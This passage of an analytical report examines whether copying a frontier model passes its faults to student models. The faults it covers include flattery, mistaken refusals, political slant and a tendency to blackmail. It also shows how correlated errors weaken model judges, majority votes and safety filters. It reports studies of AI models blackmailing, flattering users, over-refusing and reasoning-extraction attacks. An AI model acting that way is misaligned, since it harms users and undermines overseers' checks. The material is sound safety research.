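Frontier models also have faults that users can see. They tend to agree with their users, refuse some harmless requests, and lean towards certain political views. The monoculture objection is mostly about these faults, yet researchers have studied their transfer less closely than that of a preference for owls or a tendency to blackmail.

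*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* claims in its title that a habit of agreeing with users can pass on through preference data that does not show flattery. This would affect developers who use a frontier model as a judge. Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. Kimi K2.5 flattered users more than Claude Opus 4.5 did in the audit that Jack Clark described, so even if Moonshot copied Claude, the extra flattery probably came from somewhere else.

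The only result on over-refusal comes from SafeSteer, in which a student did not copy a teacher that refused nearly everything. None of the refusal experiments described so far, including the one with o1-mini, traced a particular mistaken refusal from teacher to student, so the naloxone example remains plausible but untested.

There is more evidence about political slant than about any other fault, but nearly all of it concerns Chinese positions. Conmy, CTGT and the identity experiment did not test whether an American model's views on religion or divorce pass to a student, which is what people outside the United States are most likely to worry about.

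A student model's slant can also come from somewhere other than its teacher. Conmy first considered using a base Qwen model as his student, but found that it censored Chinese subjects before he trained it. That slant may have come from web text, as may the American moral values that Haslett and colleagues found in Chinese models.

### Whether faults transfer more readily than good conduct

The transfer ratios in the table allow a rough comparison of these experiments. They are all calculated from the published figures with the same formula, using the student before training as the control where the researchers did not train a separate one.

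| Fault | Teacher and student | Same starting model | Share of the fault transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals, strongest case | Llama 2 7B to itself | Yes | 32% |
| Loss of refusals, strongest case | Qwen2.5 7B to itself | Yes | 61% |
| Harmful advice, general prompts | Llama 3.1 8B to itself | Yes | 66% |
| Harmful advice, mathematics prompts | Llama 3.1 8B to itself | Yes | 25% |
| Denying facts about China | Qwen3.5 9B to base Llama 3.2 3B | No | About 80% |
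| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B to Nemotron 3 Super | No | 22% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B to base Qwen3.5 9B | No | About 0% |
| Avoiding Chinese subjects | DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS-120B | No | About 0% |

The experiments use different tests and amounts of data, so small differences between rows mean little. But the largest share passed between models of different origin, so a different origin does not reliably protect a student. A different origin may also reduce the benefits of copying. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text that various models generated without a prompt. The model improved most when trained on its own text, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from the more capable Qwen3 8B helped less, and text from a Llama model often made it worse. Developers normally collect answers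 to chosen questions, and the results of training on those answers probably depend less on origin. Even so, developers cannot count on a different origin to block faults while letting skills through.

Only Askin and colleagues tested good and bad conduct with the same methods. They took student models that had learned to give harmful answers and retrained them with a well-behaved teacher, again on prompts unrelated to safety. With every training method, harmful answers fell almost to the original model's level, whereas harmful teachers had passed on only part of their harmful behaviour. This supports the view that good conduct spreads more easily than bad.

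The students, however, had been through extensive safety training before the researchers made them harmful, and Askin and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. Restoring a habit a model once had may be much easier than teaching it a new one, and a small developer that starts from a base model has no earlier safety training to restore. Teacher and student also started from the same weights, unlike Claude and an open model.

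The evidence from harmless data is less favourable. Training on ordinary answers weakened refusals in the Dolly experiment and passed on denials of fact in Conmy's, so a developer who copies general answers without thinking about safety could lose refusals and also gain faults. A developer who chooses its examples has more control. In Conmy's experiment, training on answers to 660 questions about China made the student more or less honest, depending on the teacher's answers, so the same method can spread good and bad conduct equally well.

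### An experiment that would measure both

To compare the two directly, researchers would have to measure how much of a teacher's good and bad conduct appears in the same student. They could take the base version and the finished assistant of one open model, such as Olmo 3, and train each on a frontier model's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. Control students would train on answers to the same prompts from people or an unrelated model. Another set of students would also train on the frontier model's refusals, to test whether faults transfer with deliberately copied safety data.

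Before training, the researchers would list what the teacher does well and badly. Good conduct could include refusing to help with weapons and admitting ignorance, and bad conduct could include flattery, a political lean and particular mistaken refusals. After training, they would calculate a transfer ratio for each item. If the average were 0.8 for the good items and 0.2 for the bad ones, the case for copying would be much stronger. If the figures were reversed, copying would be a bad choice even for a careful developer.

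Testing whether mistaken refusals transfer requires comparing which requests each model refuses, because two models can refuse equally often without refusing the same ones. Suppose the teacher refuses 40 of 400 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and so does the student. If their refusals were unrelated, about four would coincide. If 20 coincide, the student may have copied the teacher, or both may simply have refused the most alarming requests. A control student trained without the teacher's answers can separate these explanations if it also refuses 40. If it shares 12 refusals with the teacher, the teacher's answers account for about eight of the student's 20 shared refusals.

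The computing would be cheap. Conmy paid about $3 to generate 20,000 answers with Gemma 3 and $30 to train a student on them. The answers came to about 18 million tokens, which would cost $270 from a proprietary model at $15 per million. Most of the work would go into finding the teacher's faults and writing questions that reveal them, and the company that built the teacher is in the best position to do that.

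## When shared behaviour makes failures worse

Comparing which requests a teacher and a student refuse shows how much of a fault one student has copied. The harm also depends on how many other models have the same fault and whether anyone relied on those models to be different.

### A measure of failing together

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this, which they call outcome homogenization. Their main example was a job applicant whom every employer's screening software rejects. They divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate to expect if the systems failed independently:

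$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the failure rates of the $k$ systems. A value of 1 means that the systems fail together as often as they would if their failures were independent. Higher values mean that they fail together more often, and the value has no upper limit.

Suppose three models each handle 5 per cent of requests badly. If they fail independently, all three fail on 0.0125 per cent of requests, or one in 8,000. If they are exact copies, all three fail on the same 5 per cent, and H is 400.

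H measures how much failures overlap, not how much harm they cause. If the three copies improved until each failed on only 1 per cent of requests, joint failures would fall by four fifths, but H would rise to 10,000. H is therefore useful only alongside the failure rates.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail together more often. They trained simple classifiers on German loan records and American census data to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. Classifiers trained on the same examples generally failed together more often than those trained on different examples from the same source. The two sets had nearly identical error rates, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Failures also overlapped more when measured by individual than by racial group. A safety test that reports only average scores for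 subjects such as drugs or weapons could similarly miss particular requests that every model gets wrong.

Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a single collection of celebrity photographs. In the text experiments, classifiers that left the shared model unchanged failed together most often. But classifiers that left 99.92 per cent of its weights unchanged failed together no more often than classifiers that adjusted all of them. Two students built on the same base model may therefore fail differently, depending on how their developers train them.

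### Ten models and one request

Copying a careful teacher can make open models fail less often but also make them more likely to fail together. In a hypothetical example, ten open models receive the same request, and each independently handles it badly 20 per cent of the time. If their developers instead all copied one frontier model that fails only 5 per cent of the time, each model would fail less often, but all ten would succeed or fail together.

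| | Ten independent models | Ten copies of one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of models that fail | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 89% | 5% |
| Chance that six or more fail | 0.6% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | one in ten million | 5% |

For ordinary users who each rely on one model, the average failure rate matters most, and copying reduces their risk by three quarters. A criminal who wants help can try all ten models and use whichever one complies, so the risk depends on the chance that at least one fails, which copying reduces even more. But copying hurts people who compare several models to catch mistakes, because all ten models now fail together on one request in 20, which would almost never have happened otherwise. It also makes a majority vote among the models less reliable.

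How good the teacher must be depends on which of these people we consider. Copying reduces the average number of failures if the teacher fails less than 20 per cent of the time. It hinders the criminal if the teacher fails less than 89 per cent of the time, so even copying a teacher no better than the original models would help. For someone who relies on at least one of the ten models being right, copying helps only if the teacher fails less than once in ten million requests.

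Harm can also grow faster than the number of failing models. If ten coding assistants write the same security flaw into their users' programs, the same attack works against all of those programs. If harm grows with the square of the number of failing models, it averages 5.6 units for the independent models and 5 for the copies, so copying is still slightly better. If it grows with the cube, the averages are 18.6 and 50, and copying is much worse.

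The result also changes if some developers don't copy, if the copies are imperfect, or if the original models were not independent.

| Assumption | Average number that fail | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models copy, and one fails 20% of the time independently | 0.65 | 24% | 1% |
| Nine models copy, and one always complies | 1.45 | 100% | 5% |
| All ten copy imperfectly: 4% of requests defeat every model, and other failures are independent | 0.5 | 14% | 4% |
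| Nobody copies, but 10% of requests defeat every model, and other failures are independent | 2 | 72% | 10% |

In the third row each model still fails 5 per cent of the time in total, and in the last row 20 per cent.

If one of the ten developers does not copy, the criminal's chance of success is nearly five times as high as when all ten copy, but the chance that all ten models fail falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If that developer's model complies with everything, as Mistral's first release nearly did, the other nine cannot stop the criminal by copying. Ordinary users still benefit from each developer who copies.

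In the last row, where models that do not copy already share half their failures, copying a better teacher improves all three figures, including the chance that all ten fail, which falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The monoculture objection is therefore strong only if separately built models would otherwise fail on different requests.

### How often separate models already share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models naturally agree on many right answers. On Stanford University's Helm, each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs of the 349 models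 agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

Some of this similarity arises because one model is built from another. Two Llama models related in this way chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so more than 99 per cent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with making the same errors. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covers open models, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the pair's agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more than an average pair. On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, high accuracy added about 13.5 points and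 a shared developer only 2.2. More accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.46. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also reflects their confidence.

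Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions did not explain the trend, since similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

These studies compare models in pairs, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Multiplying their separate error rates gives an expected 0.04 items, so Bommasani and colleagues' measure, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures, is about 1,300. Even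 when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. It was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member alone on 71.8 per cent, although independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94 per cent. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on three sets of questions, so people share errors too, though less than the models did.

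Two other studies used the same approach. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open models as judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, tested 21 combinations of models and prompts.

| Study | Judges | Worth how many independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 |

### Whether the overlap is real

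All these figures depend on an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two models get every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Each is right half the time, so we would expect them to agree on half the questions by chance, but they agree on all of them. The extra agreement may be due entirely to some questions being harder than others for both models.

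In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) repeated the analyses of Kim and Goel and their colleagues, but estimated the difficulty of each answer option and tested whether models still agreed more than that difficulty predicted. Most of the apparent overlap shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

A second experiment by Jo and colleagues weakens this result. When they included only OpenAI's models, the measured overlap between them almost vanished, although these models probably share much of their design and data. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method estimates which questions are hard from the models' mistakes, so if all the models share a blind spot, it counts their shared failures as difficulty. This is a particular problem for studying distillation, because if every open model copied one teacher's ignorance of naloxone, the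 method would classify questions about naloxone as hard.

One way round this is to measure difficulty with people instead of models. Kohli grouped the items by how much the 100 human judges disagreed about them, and these groups explained only 6.8 per cent of the panel's shortfall. Finer groups explained more, but at least two thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained on every set of questions. So the overlap is probably real, though smaller than the simplest calculations suggest.

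### Similar answers and similar failures

Models can also resemble each other on questions with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 per cent similar. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but suggested shared data or contamination by text from other models.

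Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a subject and a format. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still passed the similarity threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so shared subject and format do not explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether people's answers would vary more.

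Models do agree strongly on the metaphor that made the study well known. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Among 43 open models in Jiang and colleagues' data, the share was 90.2 per cent. Open models may be more alike than the leading companies' models, but the two sets date from different periods and answered slightly different prompts. Time also drew some of the least varied answers among the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and they could increase variety just by changing the prompt.

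Models that answer open-ended prompts similarly are not necessarily more likely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Similarity in meaning barely predicted this overlap. Pairs with the most similar answers had an overlap score of 0.141, and those with the least similar answers scored 0.139, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

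A measure based on file compression did better. If two answers follow the same patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them alone. Tieman and Markou corrected this measure for simple differences in which characters the models used. The overlap in errors was 0.167 for the pairs closest on this measure and 0.086 for those furthest apart. The relationship is modest, and they do not claim that the patterns cause the errors. But it suggests that a developer cannot rule out shared faults just because a few of the models' answers sound different.

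### How much copying adds

The clearest evidence that distillation makes errors overlap comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small classifiers, with and without a larger teacher model, to sort jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. Two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher. But on background jets that the teacher correctly rejected, the distilled students made far fewer mistakes than students without a teacher. Distillation therefore produced both effects described in the ten-model illustration, although these classifiers are much simpler than language models.

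Experiments with language models have mostly measured habits. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models used software tools in customer-service tasks. They counted optional steps, such as looking up a booking before cancelling a flight, and ignored required ones, such as the cancellation command itself. Moonshot's Kimi-K2, in its reasoning mode, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's optional choices 82.6 per cent of the time, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did. They also distilled a student model themselves. Its habits moved towards its teacher's and away from those of a model that had not taught it, so the change was more than a general improvement in skill.

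*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work picked up the teacher's entire range of actions. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that student models reproduced their own teacher's typical phrasing more than students of other teachers did, even when all of them started from the same base models. None of these experiments measured whether students made the same mistakes as their teachers.

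Models also become alike without copying. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trained three model architectures on the same web text, six times each. How common a word is, which words usually precede it, and how close its meaning is to the surrounding text explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave it. Older models trained on other data followed the same pattern. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped instruction data between models and concluded that pretraining introduces reasoning errors that resemble human biases, and later training modifies them.

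Post-training appears to make models' mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found that shared mistakes increased with capability, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on similar human-written examples or with similar methods. The study compared only models from different developers, which excludes comparisons between a company's model and its own distilled versions, but not copying between companies.

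Surveys that try to identify copied models are less helpful. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports signs of heavy distillation in most models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. One of its measures was whether models gave a false identity under attack, but a model can call itself Claude after a light change of style, as the experiment with Olmo and Claude showed. The other was the similarity between models' answers, which could come from shared web text.

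No published study seems to have measured how much of the overlap in models' errors comes from distillation. *SynthAVE* allows a rough guess, since it reports a correlation between judges' errors of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Ten separately developed models with a correlation of 0.34 would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent models. If copying made them as alike as members of one family, they would be equivalent to about 1.7, and exact copies would be equivalent to one. On these figures, most of the independence that the monoculture objection seeks to protect is already gone, though copying could remove much of what is left. The figures come from a product-labelling task, and errors about medicine or weapons may overlap more or less.

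### Models that check one another

The independence that models still have from one another matters most where one supervises another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had chosen the same one. The overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

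Goel and colleagues found the same bias in nine model judges that marked written answers from 39 models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. Across all nine judges, a model's mark rose with its similarity to the judge, even after allowing for its real accuracy. A developer who copies a frontier model and then uses the same model to grade the copy may therefore miss the faults that were copied.

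Similar models also improve less when trained on each other's answers. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models gained most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. If open models all learn from the same few models, training them on each other's answers will correct fewer mistakes.

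The same limit applies to code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

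Shared weaknesses also help attackers. Researchers reported in 2023 that attacks developed against one model carried over better to models related to it by distillation. A criminal who needs only one cooperative model gains little from this, but it matters to a company that puts a second model in front of its assistant as a filter. If each model fails on a proportion $p$ of harmful requests, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, both fail on

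$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

of requests. The table takes $p$ to be 5 per cent and borrows the correlations from *SynthAVE*, so it is again only an illustration.

| Relation between assistant and filter | Correlation | Harmful requests that get past both | Assistant's failures that the filter stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| From different families | 0.34 | 1.9% | 63% |
| From the same family | 0.53 | 2.8% | 45% |
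| Exact copies | 1 | 5% | 0% |

A small company that distils both its assistant and its filter from one frontier model might end up near the third row. Its assistant may be safer than anything the company could have built alone, but its filter would miss more than half of the assistant's harmful answers.

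## Ways to share safety work with fewer shared errors

A company training an open model could copy less from a frontier model. It could produce its own training examples from the frontier model's written rules, or compare several models' answers before training on any of them. It could also use test questions and filters that other groups have published, without copying anyone's answers. All of these options take more work than copying one model.

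### Publishing the rules

In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values Anthropic wants its models to hold, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Anthropic released it under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI released its own rules under the same licence so that developers and researchers could adapt them.

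A document of safety rules is easier to correct than a dataset of copied answers. If a rule made a model wary of every question about opioids, a clinic that wanted its model to explain naloxone could find the rule and rewrite it. In a dataset of 100,000 copied answers, the same wariness would appear as refusals in some and vague replies in others, and the clinic would have to find every affected answer.

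A developer who copies only the rules also avoids some accidental faults. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but concedes that Claude's answers may not always live up to it. If Claude learned during training to refuse a question it should answer, the constitution would not contain that mistake. But the developer misses what Anthropic learned from testing, such as how to handle a borderline chemistry question.

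The rules do carry the company's deliberate choices, some of which serve the company. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". A hospital in Nairobi has no stake in OpenAI's reputation, and rules written partly to protect that reputation may be stricter than the hospital's patients need. But OpenAI wants outsiders to criticise the rules and help improve them, which is easier than finding a fault in a model's weights.

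### Who writes the examples

Rules affect a model only after they are turned into training text, usually by another model. In *Open Character Training*, for example, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 short constitutions by hand, each with about ten first-person statements, for characters ranging from humorous to malicious. They then trained three open assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on each constitution.

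GLM 4.5 Air, an open model from Z.AI, read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The student answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution, and was then trained with preference tuning to favour GLM's answers over its own. In a second stage, the student generated its own training text by answering ten questions about itself 1,000 times each and holding 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It was then trained on all 12,000 texts.

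The second stage made the characters more stable. In one test, the untrained model answered first and the trained model continued the conversation. The test measured how well a classifier could identify the intended character from the second answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama, the score rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after the second, and for Qwen it rose from 0.66 to 0.86.

The students also became more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", by how strongly each model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. A shared constitution and teacher can therefore make models from three companies resemble one another in character. The experiment can't separate the two influences,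 because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred answers every time. It also judged which trait each answer showed, so how it interprets "loving" may have affected the measurement as well as the training.

Different constitutions produced different characters. The "flourishing" constitution, which puts humanity's interests first, made Llama more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter than the "loving" one did. Developers who wrote their own constitutions could keep some variety among their models even if they used the same teacher model.

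The training had side effects that were not specified in the constitutions. The table shows percentage scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Student | Before | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

The misaligned character's low scores are unsurprising because its constitution told it to mislead people. But Qwen also lost about seven points with both well-meaning constitutions, several times the margin of error. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training has little or no effect on general ability, and the other two students' scores mostly support them. The two Qwen versions with well-meaning constitutions also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, so the training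 changed Qwen in ways that are hard to predict from the constitutions.

These results are better evidence about a model's manner than about its safety. Versions of Llama with different characters all declined to say where to buy steroids, some sarcastically and some poetically. The main tests measured how firmly a model kept its character and how coherent it was, not how many harmful requests it refused.

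Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model to care about animals using documents instead of example answers, but they also relied on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write all of them. Its template drew at random on 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, eight kinds of document and seven styles of reasoning. That allows 112,000 combinations, but the variety is in the topics, since the team deliberately kept the wording repetitive. They found that the choice of model to write the documents substantially affected the result.

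Two details weaken their finding that documents work better than questions and answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also graded the compassion test, and the documents gave the student about 27 times as much relevant text.

A developer can avoid using an outside writer. *Reflect* (2026) presents a method that needs no training, in which an assistant reads the principles, drafts an answer, evaluates and criticises the draft against the principles, and revises it. The method made models follow the principles significantly better without harming their factual reasoning, even when the principles were far from those the models had been trained on. If ten developers applied it to ten different models, they would share only the document of principles.

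However, the assistant has to be able to detect the flaws in its own draft. In Hugging Face's experiment with constitutional AI, a small model sometimes missed answers that broke the rules. The extra steps also make every answer slower and more expensive. A developer can reduce the delay and expense by training the model on its revised answers, but the training data would then include any errors the model missed.

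### Several teachers and local reviewers

A developer that needs a stronger teacher could use several and keep only the behavior that most of them agree on. The Allen Institute used several teachers for Olmo 3, but mostly for different kinds of data, so it did not check one teacher's refusals against another's.

A majority vote helps less when the teachers share more of their mistakes. Suppose three teachers each handle 5 per cent of requests wrongly, either by refusing a harmless one or by helping with a dangerous one, and the developer follows the majority. The table compares teachers whose mistakes are independent with teachers that share half or four fifths of their mistakes.

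| Mistakes the teachers share | All three wrong | Majority wrong | Teachers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, except by chance | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Half | 2.5% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Four fifths | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3% |

The vote removes about six in seven mistakes if the teachers are independent, but only a fifth if they share four fifths of their mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent ones, which suggests that frontier models share many of their mistakes. Teachers that had learned from one another would probably share more.

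A vote among teacher models also does not keep open models different from one another. If every small developer used the same three teachers, their models would make fewer mistakes but would still make the same ones. To avoid this, developers would have to choose different teachers or use different rules to settle the teachers' disagreements.

Local people could settle the examples on which the teacher models disagree. With about 111,000 safety examples, as in Tülu 3's data, the three teachers in the middle row of the table would disagree on about 8,100. At two minutes each, one person could review them in about 270 hours. The reviewers' decisions would reflect local law and custom, which matters most for questions about medicine, sex and religion.

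Reviewers who see only the requests on which the three teachers disagree would miss the 2.5 per cent that all three get wrong, so they would also need to check a random sample of the agreed answers. In a sample of 1,000, they could expect to find about 27 mistakes, perhaps enough to notice that several concerned overdoses. A reviewer from outside the United States may be better placed to see that pattern than another American model. Adding a fourth or fifth model might not help, since Haslett and colleagues found the same American lean in every model they surveyed.

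These figures are calculated, not measured. To test the idea, researchers could train one group of students on a single teacher and another on a panel with local review. They would need to measure both how often the students fail and how often they fail on the same requests, since a method can lower the first rate while raising the second.

### Sharing questions, tests and filters

Developers such as the Allen Institute and Alibaba already use open safety datasets. Alibaba's approach copies less of the behavior in those datasets, because it took only the prompts and had its own model write the answers.

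Google DeepMind's blackmail experiment suggests that this difference matters, since the WildGuardMix prompts raised the blackmail rate only when Gemini wrote the answers. A published collection could therefore offer its questions separately from its answers and label each answer with the model that wrote it. A developer could take the questions, which required specialists to devise, and get answers from whichever model it trusted. But a small developer's own model may answer them badly, which is why the developer wanted to copy someone else's answers.

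Shared tests carry even less risk of spreading faults, as long as developers don't train on them. But a fault the tests don't cover, such as unsafe answers in a language they leave out, can remain in every model that passes.

A small company that has distilled its assistant from a frontier model can benefit from an open filter from a different model family, which would probably stop more of the assistant's failures than one from the same family. If the assistant learned from Claude, the Allen Institute's WildGuard would be a reasonable choice, provided that WildGuard's own training did not rely on Claude. If thousands of companies installed the same filter, someone who found a way past it could use that method against all of them, but would still have to get past each company's assistant.

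### What altered answers would do to students

Some proposals to stop distillation would make it harder to share safety behaviour. In their advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to people they suspect of distilling their models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the companies could:

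- limit the depth of the model's reasoning;
- present correct information through a different line of reasoning;
- introduce inconsistencies of style;
- switch the user to a weaker model without saying so;
- add controlled noise to the outputs.

The agencies want to make the copied data less useful for teaching skills, but the same data may include refusals and admissions of ignorance. Hiding or shortening the reasoning is probably the measure that affects safety most. Most students trained on their teachers' reasons for refusing became safer, while those trained only on o1-mini's replies became less safe, though the two experiments used different teachers and prompts. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make up for missing reasoning when the aim is ability. If both results hold for frontier models, limiting the reasoning would reduce a student's safety more than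 its skill.

Switching a developer to a weaker model would affect the student's refusals less, since larger teachers were not reliably better at teaching them, but it could do more damage to the student's honesty. The weaker model would make more factual mistakes, and the student would learn to state them confidently, while its developer believed the answers came from the flagship.

Varying a model's style would mostly hide where its answers came from. The caveman rewrites mostly stopped student models from calling themselves Claude, but rewriting did not reliably stop students from picking up the preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted. A company that varied its model's style might therefore still pass on the model's faults, while removing one clue that helps others trace them.

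The agencies say that the Chinese companies run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such measures, so these companies are the most likely to notice and discard altered data. A small team without such checks would train on whatever it received.

Anthropic and OpenAI have focused on hiding their models' reasoning rather than altering the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes controls on moving reasoning between accounts and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic also bans or limits persistent abusers and charges them for blocked requests.

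OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover reasoning that its models had written while answering an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

These defences don't change the visible answers, so developers who can still collect those answers get accurate refusals but not the model's reasons for refusing. Blocking is also easier to notice than a secret change.

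Defences of this kind don't affect conversations that other people have already had. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies buy logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. Logs of ordinary work probably contain few refusals, so pushing developers towards them would increase the risk Anthropic warns about, the loss of safeguards.

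Developers can also use teacher models that no one restricts access to. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If American companies closed off their models, small developers who used Kimi instead would risk inheriting its weaker refusals and greater tendency to flatter.

### Mistaken flags

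The agencies recommend that providers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses to them. This is sensible, because otherwise an evaluator might test a weakened model and publish the results as if they came from the real one. But the recommendation doesn't cover a small company that collects refusals for its own product.

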